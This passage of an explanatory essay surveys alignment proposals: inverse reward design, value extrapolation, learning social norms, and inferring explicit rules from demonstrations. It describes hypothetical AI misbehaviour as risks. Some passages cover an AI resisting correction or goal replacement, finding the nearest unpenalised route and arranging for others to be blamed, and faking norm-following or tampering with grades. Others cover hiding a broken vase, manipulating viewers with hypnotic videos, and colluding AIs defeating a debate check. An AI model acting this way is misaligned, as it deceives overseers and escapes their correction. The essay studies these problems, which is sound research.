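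The test maps have no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero and the weight on lava makes no difference to the result. The robot therefore learns that Alice's reward tells it nothing about lava. It draws a sample of possible weights, wᵢ, and picks the path ξ with the best worst case:

ξ* = argmax_ξ min_i wᵢ·φ(ξ)

Some of the sampled weights make lava terrible, so the robot goes around it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on maps that were 5 per cent lava. Their robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it received only raw sensor data, with no feature that identified lava. It did worse when a classifier first sorted all terrain into the types Alice knew, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

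They chose the worst case because averaging would have discarded the robot's uncertainty. Maximising the expected reward over many candidates is the same as maximising their mean. But a robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, for the same reason that adding 3 to Reward B changed the AI's choice of bears. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several, including the robot's starting position. Measuring rewards relative to the average terrain in training worked best, which they attributed to the similarity between their training and test maps. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists a similar range of options, so the method allows more than one form of caution.

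Inverse reward design assumes there is a true reward to recover. This is reasonable for lava, since Alice would reject it if asked. If she had no view about the brain-tissue bears, the formula would still produce a range of candidate rewards, but none would be the one she meant.

### Staying away from the question

People could also avoid creating situations in which their values give no clear answer. Armstrong said on the AXRP podcast that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is clear. Some of the fiercest disputes concern embryos and fetuses, where the boundary is less clear. Human rights would be more complicated if many Neanderthals had survived, with different social needs and abilities. A society could draw the boundary generously, or decide not to create beings near it.

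But a powerful AI can't always stay away. Armstrong imagines that the cheapest company the AI could build would employ someone who later spends their salary on making the bears. The AI could pay more to hire someone else, but to decide whether to do that, it needs some estimate of how bad the bears would be.

One critic suggested that an AI should do nothing whenever every option looks problematic, and that people should keep it out of jobs where inaction is dangerous, such as driving a car or running a power grid. This is sensible for early systems, but it excludes them from much useful work.

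### Whether a right answer exists

Armstrong's examples from physics suggest that a concept often has one proper successor, as energy did, though temperature had two. He warned on AXRP that physics may mislead, because scientists might have discarded other possible successors. Physicists can also test a concept by whether it helps them predict the world. An AI that only had to make predictions could drop the concept "human" if it could model atoms directly. But an AI meant to protect humans needs a successor to that concept, and *Value generalisation 2* points out that no experiment can check whether it has chosen the right one.

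Armstrong's moral example, the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, is a case of successful extrapolation, but it is weak evidence that only one extension was possible. Armstrong says that people's instincts about equality point in many directions, depending on how someone tells the story. Legal equality captures some of these instincts and still permits much inequality. He thinks that people who started again from the same instincts might arrive at a different principle. He also accepts that judging whether a value has extended well is itself a value judgment, which people must extend too.

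He concludes that human value has no true essence. If it did, he argues, alignment would have to be possible in theory, though it might still fail in practice. But the primer he later wrote with Franklin and colleagues describes value extrapolation as inferring "the true underlying reward function". This may be loose wording, but it suggests the kind of essence he had denied.

A moral realist, who believes that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, would say that people are ignorant about the bears. On this view, an AI could extend human values faithfully and still preserve a mistake. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* examines arguments that could support this worry by using the evolutionary origins of values to question whether people should trust those values. Suppose people care little about the bears only because natural selection favoured concern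 for their own kin. An AI that preserved this indifference would be aligned with people's current values, but perhaps not with the values they should have. The same arguments also create a difficulty for the realist, because they cast doubt on the intuitions people would use to discover the moral truth.

Others would look for the answer in what people would want under better conditions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes these ideal preferences from people's instructions, their intentions, and the preferences their choices reveal. In one version of this idea, the AI works out what a group of moral philosophers would conclude after thinking for a thousand years, and acts on that. A defender could agree with Armstrong that no value exists independently of people, and still say that the question about the bears has an answer,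 the one informed and careful people would reach.

The disagreement is then about whether such people would all reach the same answer. Armstrong expects that a lot may depend on which analogies come to mind first. Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, also doubts that there is always a single correct extension. For example, people who start with the same values could refine them in different ways and disagree about whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments. They may still care whether an AI reasons the way they do, even if their way isn't objectively correct.

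Someone also has to decide what counts as better conditions. Armstrong's earlier plan for combining a person's preferences into a utility function left most of the inference to the AI. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), people still had to supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method of combining preferences. If people's views tend to converge after careful reflection, an AI should delay irreversible decisions while people learn more. Otherwise, it will need a policy for disagreements that remain once people have all the facts.

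### Is concept extrapolation necessary, and almost sufficient?

Armstrong argues that concept extrapolation is necessary even for a task that seems unrelated to human values. Someone tells a very powerful AI to make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, without harming anyone. The work is bound to have side effects, and the AI can't decide which ones matter by their physical size. Slightly shifting the orbits of the planets over a billion years, for example, would involve far more mass than killing everyone on Earth. The AI needs human values to know which effect is worse, and it needs to extend those values if its work leads to situations nobody has considered.

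Critics accepted that a safe AI needs some knowledge of human values but thought this a weak conclusion. One pointed out that GPT-3, an early language model, already had much of this knowledge. An AI could behave like a well-motivated personal assistant, who explains the options and asks their employer to choose, without having views on every exotic philosophical case. Armstrong answered that an AI able to judge which side effects are acceptable would already need to know so much about human values that little would remain to learn. His answer underestimates the difference between the two tasks, because an assistant can recognise many plans as clearly acceptable and decline the rest, while an AI that pursues human values without limit has to rank every plan.

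Carlsmith also favours a lower standard. His earlier essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, argues that an AI's motivations need only produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. People don't need subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. He adds that a borderline case often matters less because it is borderline. Someone who values life need not worry much about whether a self-copying computer pattern is alive. The bears are an exception because they could suffer a great deal even if they were only borderline humans.

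Manipulation is a harder case for this lower standard. Every conversation changes what people think, and a very capable AI could influence them in ways they cannot follow. The AI would have to extend the distinction between informing and manipulating people to cases its users cannot judge. Carlsmith worries that this problem will arise early, because researchers will be talking to such AIs while still working on alignment. Asking users would not solve the problem, since the AI may already have influenced their answers.

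The same difficulty affects corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Armstrong told AXRP that corrigibility extrapolates a familiar concept, the well-intentioned assistant, to an AI far more capable than the people it assists. If so, critics who would rather build a deferential AI still need at least this extrapolation to succeed.

Armstrong would rather give an AI a process for extending its values than use the usual methods of making it corrigible, which replace one goal with another. An AI that expects such a replacement may have reason to resist it. With Armstrong's process, a correction would count as information about the goal the AI already has. In retrospect, the AI's changes should resemble those of an agent that had been learning about one goal all along. But the AI must also judge when human feedback is reliable. Armstrong said this would be easy for an AI that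 had the real human value function, but he doesn't believe such a function exists. The process therefore has to supply its own standard for good feedback, and he did not specify one.

The argument that concept extrapolation is almost sufficient is weaker. The alignment researcher Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, considers it harder to aim a very capable AI at anything than to decide where to aim it. An AI might predict exactly how people would extend their idea of harm and still pursue something else. *Value generalisation 2* acknowledges this danger and proposes building the ability to extend values into an AI's goals from the start. It also concedes that the same ability would help an AI extend its factual concepts, making it more capable. Until someone has a method for giving an AI its goals in this way, "almost sufficient" assumes a solution to the problem Soares considers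 harder. On AXRP, Armstrong made the more modest claim that having an AI's goals change along with its model of the world would solve part of the alignment problem.

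## The proposal to learn norms instead of values

A cleaner will avoid breaking the vase in her client's hallway even if the client has never mentioned it. She knows that people consider it wrong to break a client's vase, and roughly what would happen if she did. She doesn't need a theory of what the client values, or of how those values would extend to cases like Armstrong's living teddy bears. Supporters of norm learning want to give an AI the same ability, so that people could trust it with incomplete instructions before working out everything they want.

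### Why contracts have gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield begin with what economists call a complete contingent contract, which fixes a worker's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Such a contract would align the worker perfectly with her employer, but in practice nobody can write one. Even a seemingly complete agreement, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, leaves out exceptions that both sides take for granted. The farmer need not deliver if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, and the buyer need not pay for rotten peas.

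Economists have several explanations for these gaps, and most have a counterpart in the design of reward functions:

| Why contracts have gaps | Why reward functions have gaps |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every contingency | Designers overlook side effects |
| Working out and drafting more terms costs too much | More engineering costs too much |
| A court could not observe or verify some facts | Nobody knows how to make a machine learn some things |
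| The parties plan to renegotiate once they know more | Designers plan to revise the reward later |

Filling in only the easy gaps can make matters worse. A school that pays teachers by test scores encourages them to neglect whatever the tests don't measure, so a fixed salary may be better. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers may have to weaken a self-driving car's reward for speed if they can't reliably reward cooperative driving.

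The example of the worker who walks around a vase comes from a puzzle that Dario Amodei and colleagues posed in 2016. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later someone puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on the boxes. A human worker would walk around the vase because law and custom add an implied term to her written contract. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. Law and custom also protect her from unreasonable demands, such as having to finish the job when her employer has locked her out.

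A rule against breaking vases would not replace this background. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, but if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and hinder their recovery, they may care a great deal. The worker predicts how her community would judge each case, and when she can't, she can turn to lawyers and courts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want an AI to make the same prediction and to count it against an action if the community would judge that action wrong.

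They acknowledge that fines and dismissal are hard to apply to a machine, so they look instead to guilt and shame, which make people respond to disapproval they only imagine. The machine's equivalent would be a penalty in its calculations whenever it predicts disapproval. Its designers would still have to choose how large that penalty is compared with the reward for a box.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that preferences often follow from norms, so norms are not just widely shared preferences that standard value learning could pick up. The worker prefers to walk around the vase partly because she has already predicted what others would do if she broke it. An AI that recorded only her preference would miss this reason, and its record would be out of date as soon as the community's rule changed.

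### Learning what not to do

Rohin Shah draws on this argument in *Value Learning*, but for a more modest purpose. He divides the alignment problem into learning what to do and learning what not to do. He argues that ordinary AI research will keep making progress on what to do, while catastrophes happen when an AI doesn't know what not to do. People can tolerate an AI that misunderstands some of their wishes, as long as it doesn't prevent them from building a better one.

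In Shah's picture, people remain in charge of overall direction and use AI systems as tools to make better decisions and develop better technologies. If they eventually want an AI to settle space according to human values without supervision, they can first take time to work out what those values are. They could also postpone deciding whether anyone should make living teddy bears.

Shah is optimistic mainly because people can already learn norms. Nobody has a good definition of human values, and people don't know their own values, if they have any in the required sense. But children learn not to litter, not to take other people's things, and not to say certain things in public. Researchers also know many norms well enough to check whether a machine follows them. Shah concludes that learning norms is probably easier than ambitious value learning, though he doesn't claim it is easier than other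 approaches, such as corrigibility.

This is good evidence that learners with human instincts and abilities can solve the problem, but weaker evidence that a machine can if it lacks those instincts and has greater abilities.

Shah suggested two places to start. The first is to infer norms from the state in which people keep their surroundings. His project with Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, described in the Alignment Newsletter, uses this idea. A vase is easy to knock over, so if it is still standing, people have probably taken care to avoid it. By similar reasoning, a clean carpet suggests a norm against muddy shoes. The second is research on ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent joins a team, for example in football, without prior coordination. Other researchers have since built algorithms that infer explicit rules.

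Shah claims that following norms is plausibly sufficient to avoid catastrophe, while Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield claim that using norms is necessary for aligning an AI with human values. Neither claim implies the other, since an AI might need much else in addition to norms, or norms might be enough to prevent catastrophe when another method would also have worked.

The vase example only partly supports the claim that norms are necessary. If every reward function has gaps, something outside it has to fill them, but that need not be a community's norms. Armstrong would have the AI fill them by extending what its designers meant. Shah's claim that norms are sufficient holds only if they rule out every catastrophic action that a capable AI could find.

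### How norms differ from values

Most norms prohibit things, whereas values also give people aims to pursue. The difference is one of degree, because norms can also require actions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* notes in its definition. In many places, for example, people are expected to help someone lying injured in the street. A robot that had learned only prohibitions might stay out of a burning flat because nobody had invited it in. Doing nothing can also breach a norm, as when a robot stands still in a doorway and traps whoever is inside.

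Norms also leave many courses of action open. A reward function ranks all of a cleaner's possible routines and tells a robot to find the best one. The norms of cleaning let her start with the kitchen or the bathroom, and no routine is the most norm-abiding of all. Shah regards this as a technical difficulty, because most machine learning works by optimising something. One existing technique looks for the policy π that solves

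maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where R is the expected reward for the task, C is the expected cost of breaking rules, and d is the most that the designers will tolerate. Shah mentions this kind of method as a possible use for learned prohibitions. But the AI still maximises R, so it has a reason to look for actions that raise R without adding to C.

Finally, norms belong to groups. Someone who wants to drive safely may not care whether people drive on the left or the right, but everyone has to choose the same side. An AI that knew every driver's values but not the local rule would not know which side to drive on. A commenter on Shah's essay pointed out that people have already reconciled many of their conflicting wishes in forming their norms, so an AI that learns norms doesn't have to add up everyone's preferences. It still has to work out which group's norms apply, and large or old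 groups often have several sets of norms.

### Correct behaviour and unreliable teachers

In *Learning Normativity*, Abram Demski agrees that norms come from negotiation between people and don't necessarily maximise any set of values. But the "normativity" he wants an AI to learn is correct behaviour in general, including correct ways of thinking, and not just a list of things to avoid.

His main example is language. Children hear plenty of mistakes and mostly learn not to treat them as correct, whereas a GPT model trained to imitate human text learns to reproduce them. Adults can't teach a language by stating its rules, because even linguists are still working them out, and the rules people can state have exceptions. People are also better at recognising correct usage than at producing it. A learner with this ability can correct its own attempts, so it may speak better than the people it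 learned from.

Demski concludes that a learner should not treat any single kind of feedback as final. Teachers make mistakes, dictionaries contain misprints, and someone can corrupt a reward signal. This focus on the unreliability of each piece of evidence differs from Shah's focus on how well people learn norms. The unreliability matters for a robot that learns from disapproval, because if it treats a frown as the definition of wrongdoing, it has as much reason to hide a broken vase as to avoid breaking it.

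### Norms that people could agree to

In a 2022 talk, the AI researcher Tan Zhi-Xuan proposed a view based on contracts between members of a society. An AI aligned with one person's preferences could be disastrous for everyone else. An AI that maximised the sum of everyone's preferences would have to learn them all, and Zhi-Xuan expected practical and political obstacles. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds two philosophical objections. Preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and some values may have no common scale, as in Armstrong's example of the Mona Lisa and human lives.

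Zhi-Xuan proposes that people instead agree on separate norms for each role an AI fills, such as household robot, traffic controller or market forecaster. Like employment contracts, these norms would have implied terms. Zhi-Xuan expects nearly every role to carry some limit on acquiring power, which an AI could learn from how people behave in similar roles and what they condemn. The AI would consider several interpretations of each norm, track its uncertainty about which terms are missing, and ask people when either affected what it should do.

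Shah's AI would follow the norms it finds, whereas Zhi-Xuan wants AI systems eventually to follow the norms that a society would agree to after careful discussion among equals. These systems could point out conflicting laws or suggest revisions, but would generally need approval from the relevant human body before acting on a new rule. Zhi-Xuan's proposal thus answers the objection that norm-following would keep society as it is.

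However, relying on imagined agreement brings back a difficulty with value extrapolation, since someone must say which conditions make the agreement count. Zhi-Xuan hopes that free expression and equal standing would lead people towards moral progress. A commenter replied that under majority rule 60 per cent of the public could agree to exploit the other 40 per cent, and that requiring unanimity might mean nothing is ever settled.

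### Why a written constitution is not enough

Some developers train their models on a written list of principles, a method called constitutional AI. In the talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) argued that such a list cannot replace a community's norms. A national constitution uses broad phrases such as "due process" so that the text can survive great changes. These phrases settle disputes only because the country also has courts, with rules about who may argue, what counts as evidence and how nine judges resolve a disagreement. A model that has only the text must guess what those institutions would decide.

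Hadfield gave the example of an image generator instructed not to draw only white men. If a user asks for pictures of German soldiers from 1943, it may still apply that instruction. A human illustrator would know what the client needed, or would ask whether the pictures were for a history lesson or for a production like Lin-Manuel Miranda's *Hamilton*, which cast non-white actors as America's founders.

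An audience member asked whether developers could simply extract people's knowledge of their institutions through human feedback. Hadfield agreed that people carry such knowledge, but said it goes out of date. During the COVID pandemic, for example, the norms about wearing masks changed quickly. An AI therefore has to keep observing the community after its training ends. She thinks it should pay particular attention to what people punish, because punishment sustains norms.

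She also wants institutions that an AI can consult. These could include juries of ordinary people who judge whether an AI's behaviour is acceptable, and online services that classify a proposed action while the AI waits. Her laboratory hopes to train models in the conventions of normative argument, such as the requirement that a lawyer either be consistent with earlier judgments or justify departing from them.

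Hadfield's criticism is strongest against a fixed text with no interpreter. A company could revise its principles and publish rulings on hard cases, but it would then be running the kind of institution she describes. Her other objection, that it is undemocratic for researchers to choose the values, would still apply.

### Bad norms

Hadfield acknowledges that the world contains terrible communities and terrible value systems. She calls this "the human problem" and thinks engineers can't solve it by putting good values into machines. Any engineer who tried would first have to decide which values are good, and people disagree about that.

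This is a fair reply to anyone who believes value learning avoids the problem, but norm learning may make the problem worse. In Hadfield's account, a normatively competent AI works out what it must do in a community and what it must punish. In a town that persecutes a minority, it would learn to shun the victims and anyone who helps them. Bad norms have often weakened because some people refused to enforce them. If thousands of AI systems enforced a norm without exception, reformers would have much less room to challenge it.

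Someone else in the audience worried that institutions would lose touch with people if AI systems ran them, since institutions have so far depended on human participants who could resist. Hadfield answered that an AI can follow an institution's decisions without having a vote in it or sitting on its juries. But she expects that if AI agents run businesses and sign contracts, societies will have to decide whether the agents can sue and take part in making the rules.

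### The nearest permitted route

One of the pitfalls Shah lists applies to any goal-directed AI under prohibitions. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general case. Suppose an AI's criterion ranks plan X highest, and the designers add a penalty that they think excludes everything like X. The AI may then choose X′, the plan most similar to X that doesn't trigger the penalty.

For example, the robot might earn one point for each box it carries in an hour and lose 100 points if it knocks over the vase. The numbers here are invented:

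| Plan | Boxes | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight through the vase | 60 | 100 | −40 |
| Put the vase on a windy ledge, then go straight | 58 | 0 | 58 |
| Walk around the vase | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Suppose a robot puts a vase on a ledge, and the next gust of wind breaks it. If the designers then prohibit ledges, the robot can leave the vase behind a door, where the next visitor will hit it. A human worker knows that people would blame her for either plan. An AI that predicted blame would therefore do better than one that followed a list of prohibitions, but it could still gain by arranging for people to blame the visitor.

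*Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions* raises a related worry about an AI with several learned motives. If one is a motive against killing, the others may lead the AI to choose a plan in which the killing is too inconspicuous to activate that motive. The essay recommends giving the AI a motive to protect people instead, because the AI would then have a reason to look for hidden dangers to them. This is a good argument against relying on prohibitions alone, but the AI would have to know what protecting people means in unfamiliar circumstances, which is a problem of value extrapolation.

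When a commenter asked how serious the problem was, Shah said it was too early to tell. He thought an AI with fixed norms would very likely find such routes, but that things might be fine if the norms changed as fast as the world did.

That may be hard to achieve, since another of Shah's pitfalls is that powerful AI would speed up technological change. One commenter imagined a society in which people may say whatever they like and try to be interesting. Human speakers can do little harm this way, but a far more capable AI might compose a sequence of words that took over its listeners' attention completely, without breaking any norm. Shah agreed that this could happen and classed it as a case where technology requires norms to change quickly.

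A critic of Zhi-Xuan's proposal argued that human norms work among beings with human habits and limitations, and might fail in a society of octopuses, even if the octopuses had studied people carefully. The rules on lobbying, for instance, may depend on a rough balance between the power to persuade and the power to resist persuasion, which AI systems could upset. Zhi-Xuan thought this would become a serious problem mainly once AI systems ran most of the economy, and that a gradual transition would give people time to adjust their norms. Zhi-Xuan conceded that the worry would be very relevant if the transition were sudden, though learning preferences would then be even harder.

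In Armstrong's terms, speakers' ability to influence others is a feature that hardly varied while people were forming the norm. "People may say anything" and "people may influence one another to a moderate degree" permitted the same conduct as long as all the speakers were human. The two rules differ in what they permit once an AI can speak, and the community's past sanctions don't show which one it meant.

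### Normal results by abnormal means

Armstrong had a similar debate with Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, who doubted that a safe AI needs to extrapolate human values. As Armstrong understood him, Byrnes wanted an AI to learn to behave in ways that don't seem dangerous. It would do the kinds of things people normally do, with the usual kinds of results.

Armstrong called this sensible but saw a crucial flaw, which is that an AI can achieve typical results in an atypical way. Suppose it makes a video to persuade someone to follow a reasonable course of action. The video looks ordinary, and people often find videos convincing, but the AI has chosen a colour scheme that hypnotises this particular viewer. A person who checked the action and its result would find nothing unusual in either. Armstrong concluded that, for an AI with superhuman abilities, "typical consequences" means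 "consequences that seem typical to a human observer", so the AI can do anything that looks acceptable.

He mentioned an old idea of his for preventing this, making the AI plan using only a human model of the world. An AI that didn't know about hypnotic colours couldn't choose them. He had not developed the idea far, and thought ensuring the AI had no hidden abilities would be a much harder problem.

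Byrnes replied that Armstrong was assuming that people would train the AI by grading its behaviour, and that the AI would try to get high grades. He agreed that such an AI might learn to appear helpful and norm-following without being so, or might tamper with the grades. He had slight hope that this design could be made to work if researchers became much better at understanding an AI's internal workings. But he preferred another design, intended to produce an AI that really was helpful and norm-following.

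The difference matters for the video because a human grader sees only the finished product, while the AI knows why it chose the colours. If the AI compared its whole plan with its concept of normal, helpful conduct, it could recognise that hypnotising a viewer does not fit. Armstrong's example is therefore a strong objection to judging an AI by appearances, but a weaker one to Byrnes's preferred design. That design still requires the AI to extrapolate a concept, though one that covers far less than all of human values, because it must have the right concept of normal conduct and apply it to methods that no human has used.

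Another participant suggested an external check, in which one AI would present a plan to a human judge and a second AI would present the best case against it to a different judge. If the judges' reactions differed wildly, people would know that something strange had happened to at least one judge. The check assumes that the two AIs are about equally persuasive and don't cooperate.

Armstrong also argued that an AI couldn't avoid the problem by asking for guidance, because it would need to know which questions matter. "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is usually a pointless question, but it is vital when a cat is trapped between the AI and the wall. He thought an AI could ask good questions much more easily if it already knew how people's preferences extend to new situations, and he was not sure it could ask them otherwise.

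A commenter answered that people manage this all the time. If Alice wants to help Bob, she can ask him sensible questions without knowing how his values would extend to every new situation. The commenter thought she could even help an alien, though she would make mistakes, probably not catastrophic ones. Armstrong disagreed for a sufficiently strange alien, because Alice would interpret its words and behaviour through human assumptions unless she understood how its mind worked. The commenter replied that she should learn that first and be very cautious until she had.

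They still disagreed about whether an intelligent outsider could learn this by observation. Armstrong thinks it may be impossible, and an earlier mathematical result gives him some support. It shows that a creature's behaviour fits many combinations of goals and errors, and that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't reliably pick out the right one. The commenter knew of the result but was not convinced that it would stop a very intelligent Alice from learning it. Both accept that an AI can be aligned without knowing all human values, but Armstrong thinks it must start with enough correct assumptions about people to work out the rest as it needs them.

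## Inferring explicit rules from what people do

Suppose a care robot looks after a sick man who only sometimes wants help, and who only occasionally tells the robot whether he does. The robot should help from the moment he consents until he withdraws his consent, then leave him alone until he consents again. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) uses this task to compare two ways of learning from a demonstrator who already follows the rule: inverse reinforcement learning, which produces a reward function, and norm inference, which produces a logical formula that a person can read.

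### Writing and scoring a rule

Kasenberg and colleagues write rules in linear temporal logic, which adds four operators to "not", "and" and "if":

- X p: p is true at the next time step.
- G p: p is true now and at every later step.
- F p: p is true now or at some later step.
- p U q: q becomes true at some point, and p is true until then.

The care robot's rule is

G( (consent → (X care) U withdrawal) ∧ (withdrawal → (¬X care) U consent) )

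Whenever he consents, he receives care until he withdraws consent, and whenever he withdraws it, he receives no care until he consents again.

A norm inference program has to find such a formula from the demonstrations alone. It prefers short formulas, and it also prefers those that the demonstrator broke much less than a robot acting at random would have:

score(φ) = Viol(demonstrator) − Viol(random)

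Viol is the smallest number of time steps one would have to delete from a record to make the rest comply with φ, with later steps counting for less. If the candidate rule is "never enter the bedroom", and the demonstrator spent one step there where a random robot would have spent eight, the score is about −7, where lower is better. The comparison excludes empty rules such as "always be somewhere in the house", which scores zero because nobody can break it. The program makes new formulas from old ones, a technique called genetic programming, and keeps those that no other formula beats on both length and score.

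This way of counting gives the wrong result for the consent rule. Suppose the man withdraws his consent and the robot carries on helping for twenty steps, until he consents again. Deleting those twenty steps would make the record comply, but so would deleting the single step in which he withdrew. Viol uses the smaller number, so ignoring him for twenty steps counts as no worse than ignoring him for two, even though Kasenberg and colleagues meant longer violations to count as worse.

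### Why the rule needs memory

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the best action depends only on the present state. Suppose the state contains only what the man is signalling now, which is usually nothing. Two different histories then lead to the same state:

| What the man did | Present state | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Consented, then said nothing | Silence | Help |
| Withdrew consent, then said nothing | Silence | Stay away |

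A reward based only on the present state must rank helping and staying away the same way whenever the man is silent. The robot will therefore either help a man who has refused or neglect one who has agreed, depending on which action scores higher. More demonstrations can't change this, but adding the man's last signal to the state can. The designers can then give the robot 1 point whenever its action matches that signal.

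Kasenberg and colleagues expected this reply, and they answer that designers who know what the robot must remember already more or less know the norm. Storing the whole history would avoid having to choose what to remember, but the robot would then never be in the same state twice and could not generalise. Norm inference instead works out what to remember while learning the rule. The program turns each candidate formula into an automaton, a simple machine that stores just enough of the past to check whether the robot is complying. The researchers concede that other methods, such as a neural network with memory, could in principle do the same for a reward function, though the result would be harder for people to read.

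The experiment supports the argument less well than it seems to. The demonstrator supplied 30 runs of 30 steps, with a one-in-ten chance of each signal at every step. After inverse reinforcement learning, the robot did the wrong thing in 30 to 70 per cent of steps in each of 500 trials. But the state also recorded whether the robot had given care in the previous step, which is all the memory it needs. A robot that repeats its last action whenever the man is silent will follow the rule perfectly after his first signal. The learner could not learn this policy because its reward assigned values only to states, not to actions. The robot's actions did not affect the man's next signal, so under any such reward the same action was best in every state. A robot that always helps, or never does, is wrong about half the time, which fits the result.

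Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, give an example without this loophole. It has three states, which can be pictured as a pharmacy, a hall and a ward. A robot that enters the hall from the pharmacy or the ward must leave by the door to the other room. The right door therefore depends on where the robot came from, and nothing in the hall shows which room that was. Arnold and colleagues say that any fixed choice will be wrong half the time. That is true of the demonstrator's visits to the hall, but a robot that acts on a fixed choice does worse. If it always takes the door to the ward, it soon only goes back and forth between the ward and the hall.

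### What the two methods recovered

Kasenberg and colleagues also tested whether norm inference works when the demonstrator is seeking reward rather than following a rule. They gave each square of a four-by-four grid a random value and had the demonstrator collect as much as it could, although one move in five went in the wrong direction. In many of the 50 trials, a robot that followed an inferred rule earned about as much as the demonstrator. The researchers compare this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims.

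| Task | Inverse reinforcement learning | Norm inference |
|---|---|---|
| Care with consent | Wrong in 30–70% of steps | Not run |
| Grid with random rewards | Not run | Close to the demonstrator's reward in many trials |

The researchers therefore never compared the two methods on the same task. The consent formula is so long that the search would have been slow, and they assumed without testing that inverse reinforcement learning would succeed when the demonstrator was following a reward.

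They also did not change the setting after training, so it is unclear how well either method carries over. The rules from the grid refer to particular squares and would be as useless in a rearranged grid as a list of rewards for those squares. The robot could apply the consent rule to another patient, as long as it could still recognise consent. Kasenberg and colleagues admit that someone has to supply propositions such as consent. If the new patient nods while half asleep, the formula stays the same but it is unclear whether "consent" applies, which is the splintering problem in a rule instead of a reward.

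One advantage of an explicit rule is that people can inspect it. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* adds that an agent can point to such a rule to justify what it did, even when two of its norms conflict. Arnold and colleagues give an example where being able to inspect the rule would help. A customer wants a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to her, and being caught stealing costs her the equivalent of $100. If the chance of being caught is below 30 per cent, she does better on average by stealing than by buying, and a machine that learns from such customers will learn to steal. A machine that inferred norms from thieves would also learn bad ones, but a person could read the resulting rule and delete it.

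### A probability for each rule

Searching through all possible formulas is slow. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) instead give a newcomer a list of 68 candidate norms and have it assign a probability to each. Their agents live in a simulated world where they eat apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Some candidates are prohibitions, such as a ban on moving to a square with apples in another agent's territory. Others are obligations with a trigger and a deadline, such as requiring a cleaner who finds the river more than 30 per cent polluted to clean it within 20 steps.

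The newcomer assumes that everyone else knows the norms and mostly follows them while pursuing their own interests. When it sees an action a, it updates its belief in norm v by Bayes' rule:

P(v | a) = P(a | v) P(v) / [ P(a | v) P(v) + P(a | not v) P(not v) ]

It estimates how likely the action is with and without the norm by working out how good each available action would be for the other agent. It treats the probability of an action with value Q as proportional to exp(Q), so better actions are more likely but not certain.

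For example, suppose a neighbour passes an apple in someone else's territory, and taking it would be worth 0.85 more to her than walking on. Without a norm against it, she takes the apple with probability 0.7. If there is a norm and breaking it costs her 3.05, that probability falls to 0.1. The newcomer starts with a belief of 0.05 in the norm. The neighbour leaves the apple alone, so the new belief is

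0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14

One act of restraint nearly triples the probability that the newcomer assigns to the norm, and after six such acts the newcomer is 97 per cent sure of it. If someone then takes an apple, the probability falls to about 85 per cent, so the newcomer can keep believing in a norm that people occasionally break.

In the first experiment, the newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. It learned most of them within 300 time steps, whereas earlier methods that learned habits by trial and error had needed millions. By the end, it assigned a probability of at least 0.95 to 83 per cent of the norms in force, but only 32 per cent of the norms it rated that highly were real. When the others followed just one norm, that share was 6 per cent.

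Some of the false norms were prohibitions that everyone had obeyed by accident. The newcomer concluded, for instance, that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent polluted. The cleaners had never let it get that dirty, so nobody had ever moved in those conditions. The newcomer also accepted overlapping versions of the same rule, because it updated each norm's probability separately, even when another norm already explained the evidence.

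The newcomer also made the opposite mistake, missing a real duty because it was hard to fulfil. A farmer was supposed to pay the cleaner in apples, but had to chase the cleaner around to do so and often failed, so the newcomer's belief in this duty reached only about 0.4. The experiments had no sanctions, and a complaint from an unpaid cleaner might have corrected the error.

The researchers then had six agents die and be replaced by newcomers over three generations. A prohibition against eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even when agents lived for 600. Each obligation applied to a single role, so a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. The agents also drew a fresh sample of norms to follow every ten steps, and abandoned a duty halfway through if it wasn't in the new sample.

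In the last experiment, three agents began with no established norms. By trying out possible norms and watching one another, they came to agree on a shared set, including many silly rules. Their preference for following whatever they believed the norms to be was enough to sustain a pointless norm. This preference is useful in a newcomer to a well-run community, but it could also lead a group of such machines to settle on rules that nobody wanted.

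### Evidence from clean carpets and unused short cuts

Bayes' rule also applies to Shah's suggestion that a robot could infer norms from the state of a room. For each thing people might care about, the robot estimates how likely they would have been to leave the room as it is if they cared about it.

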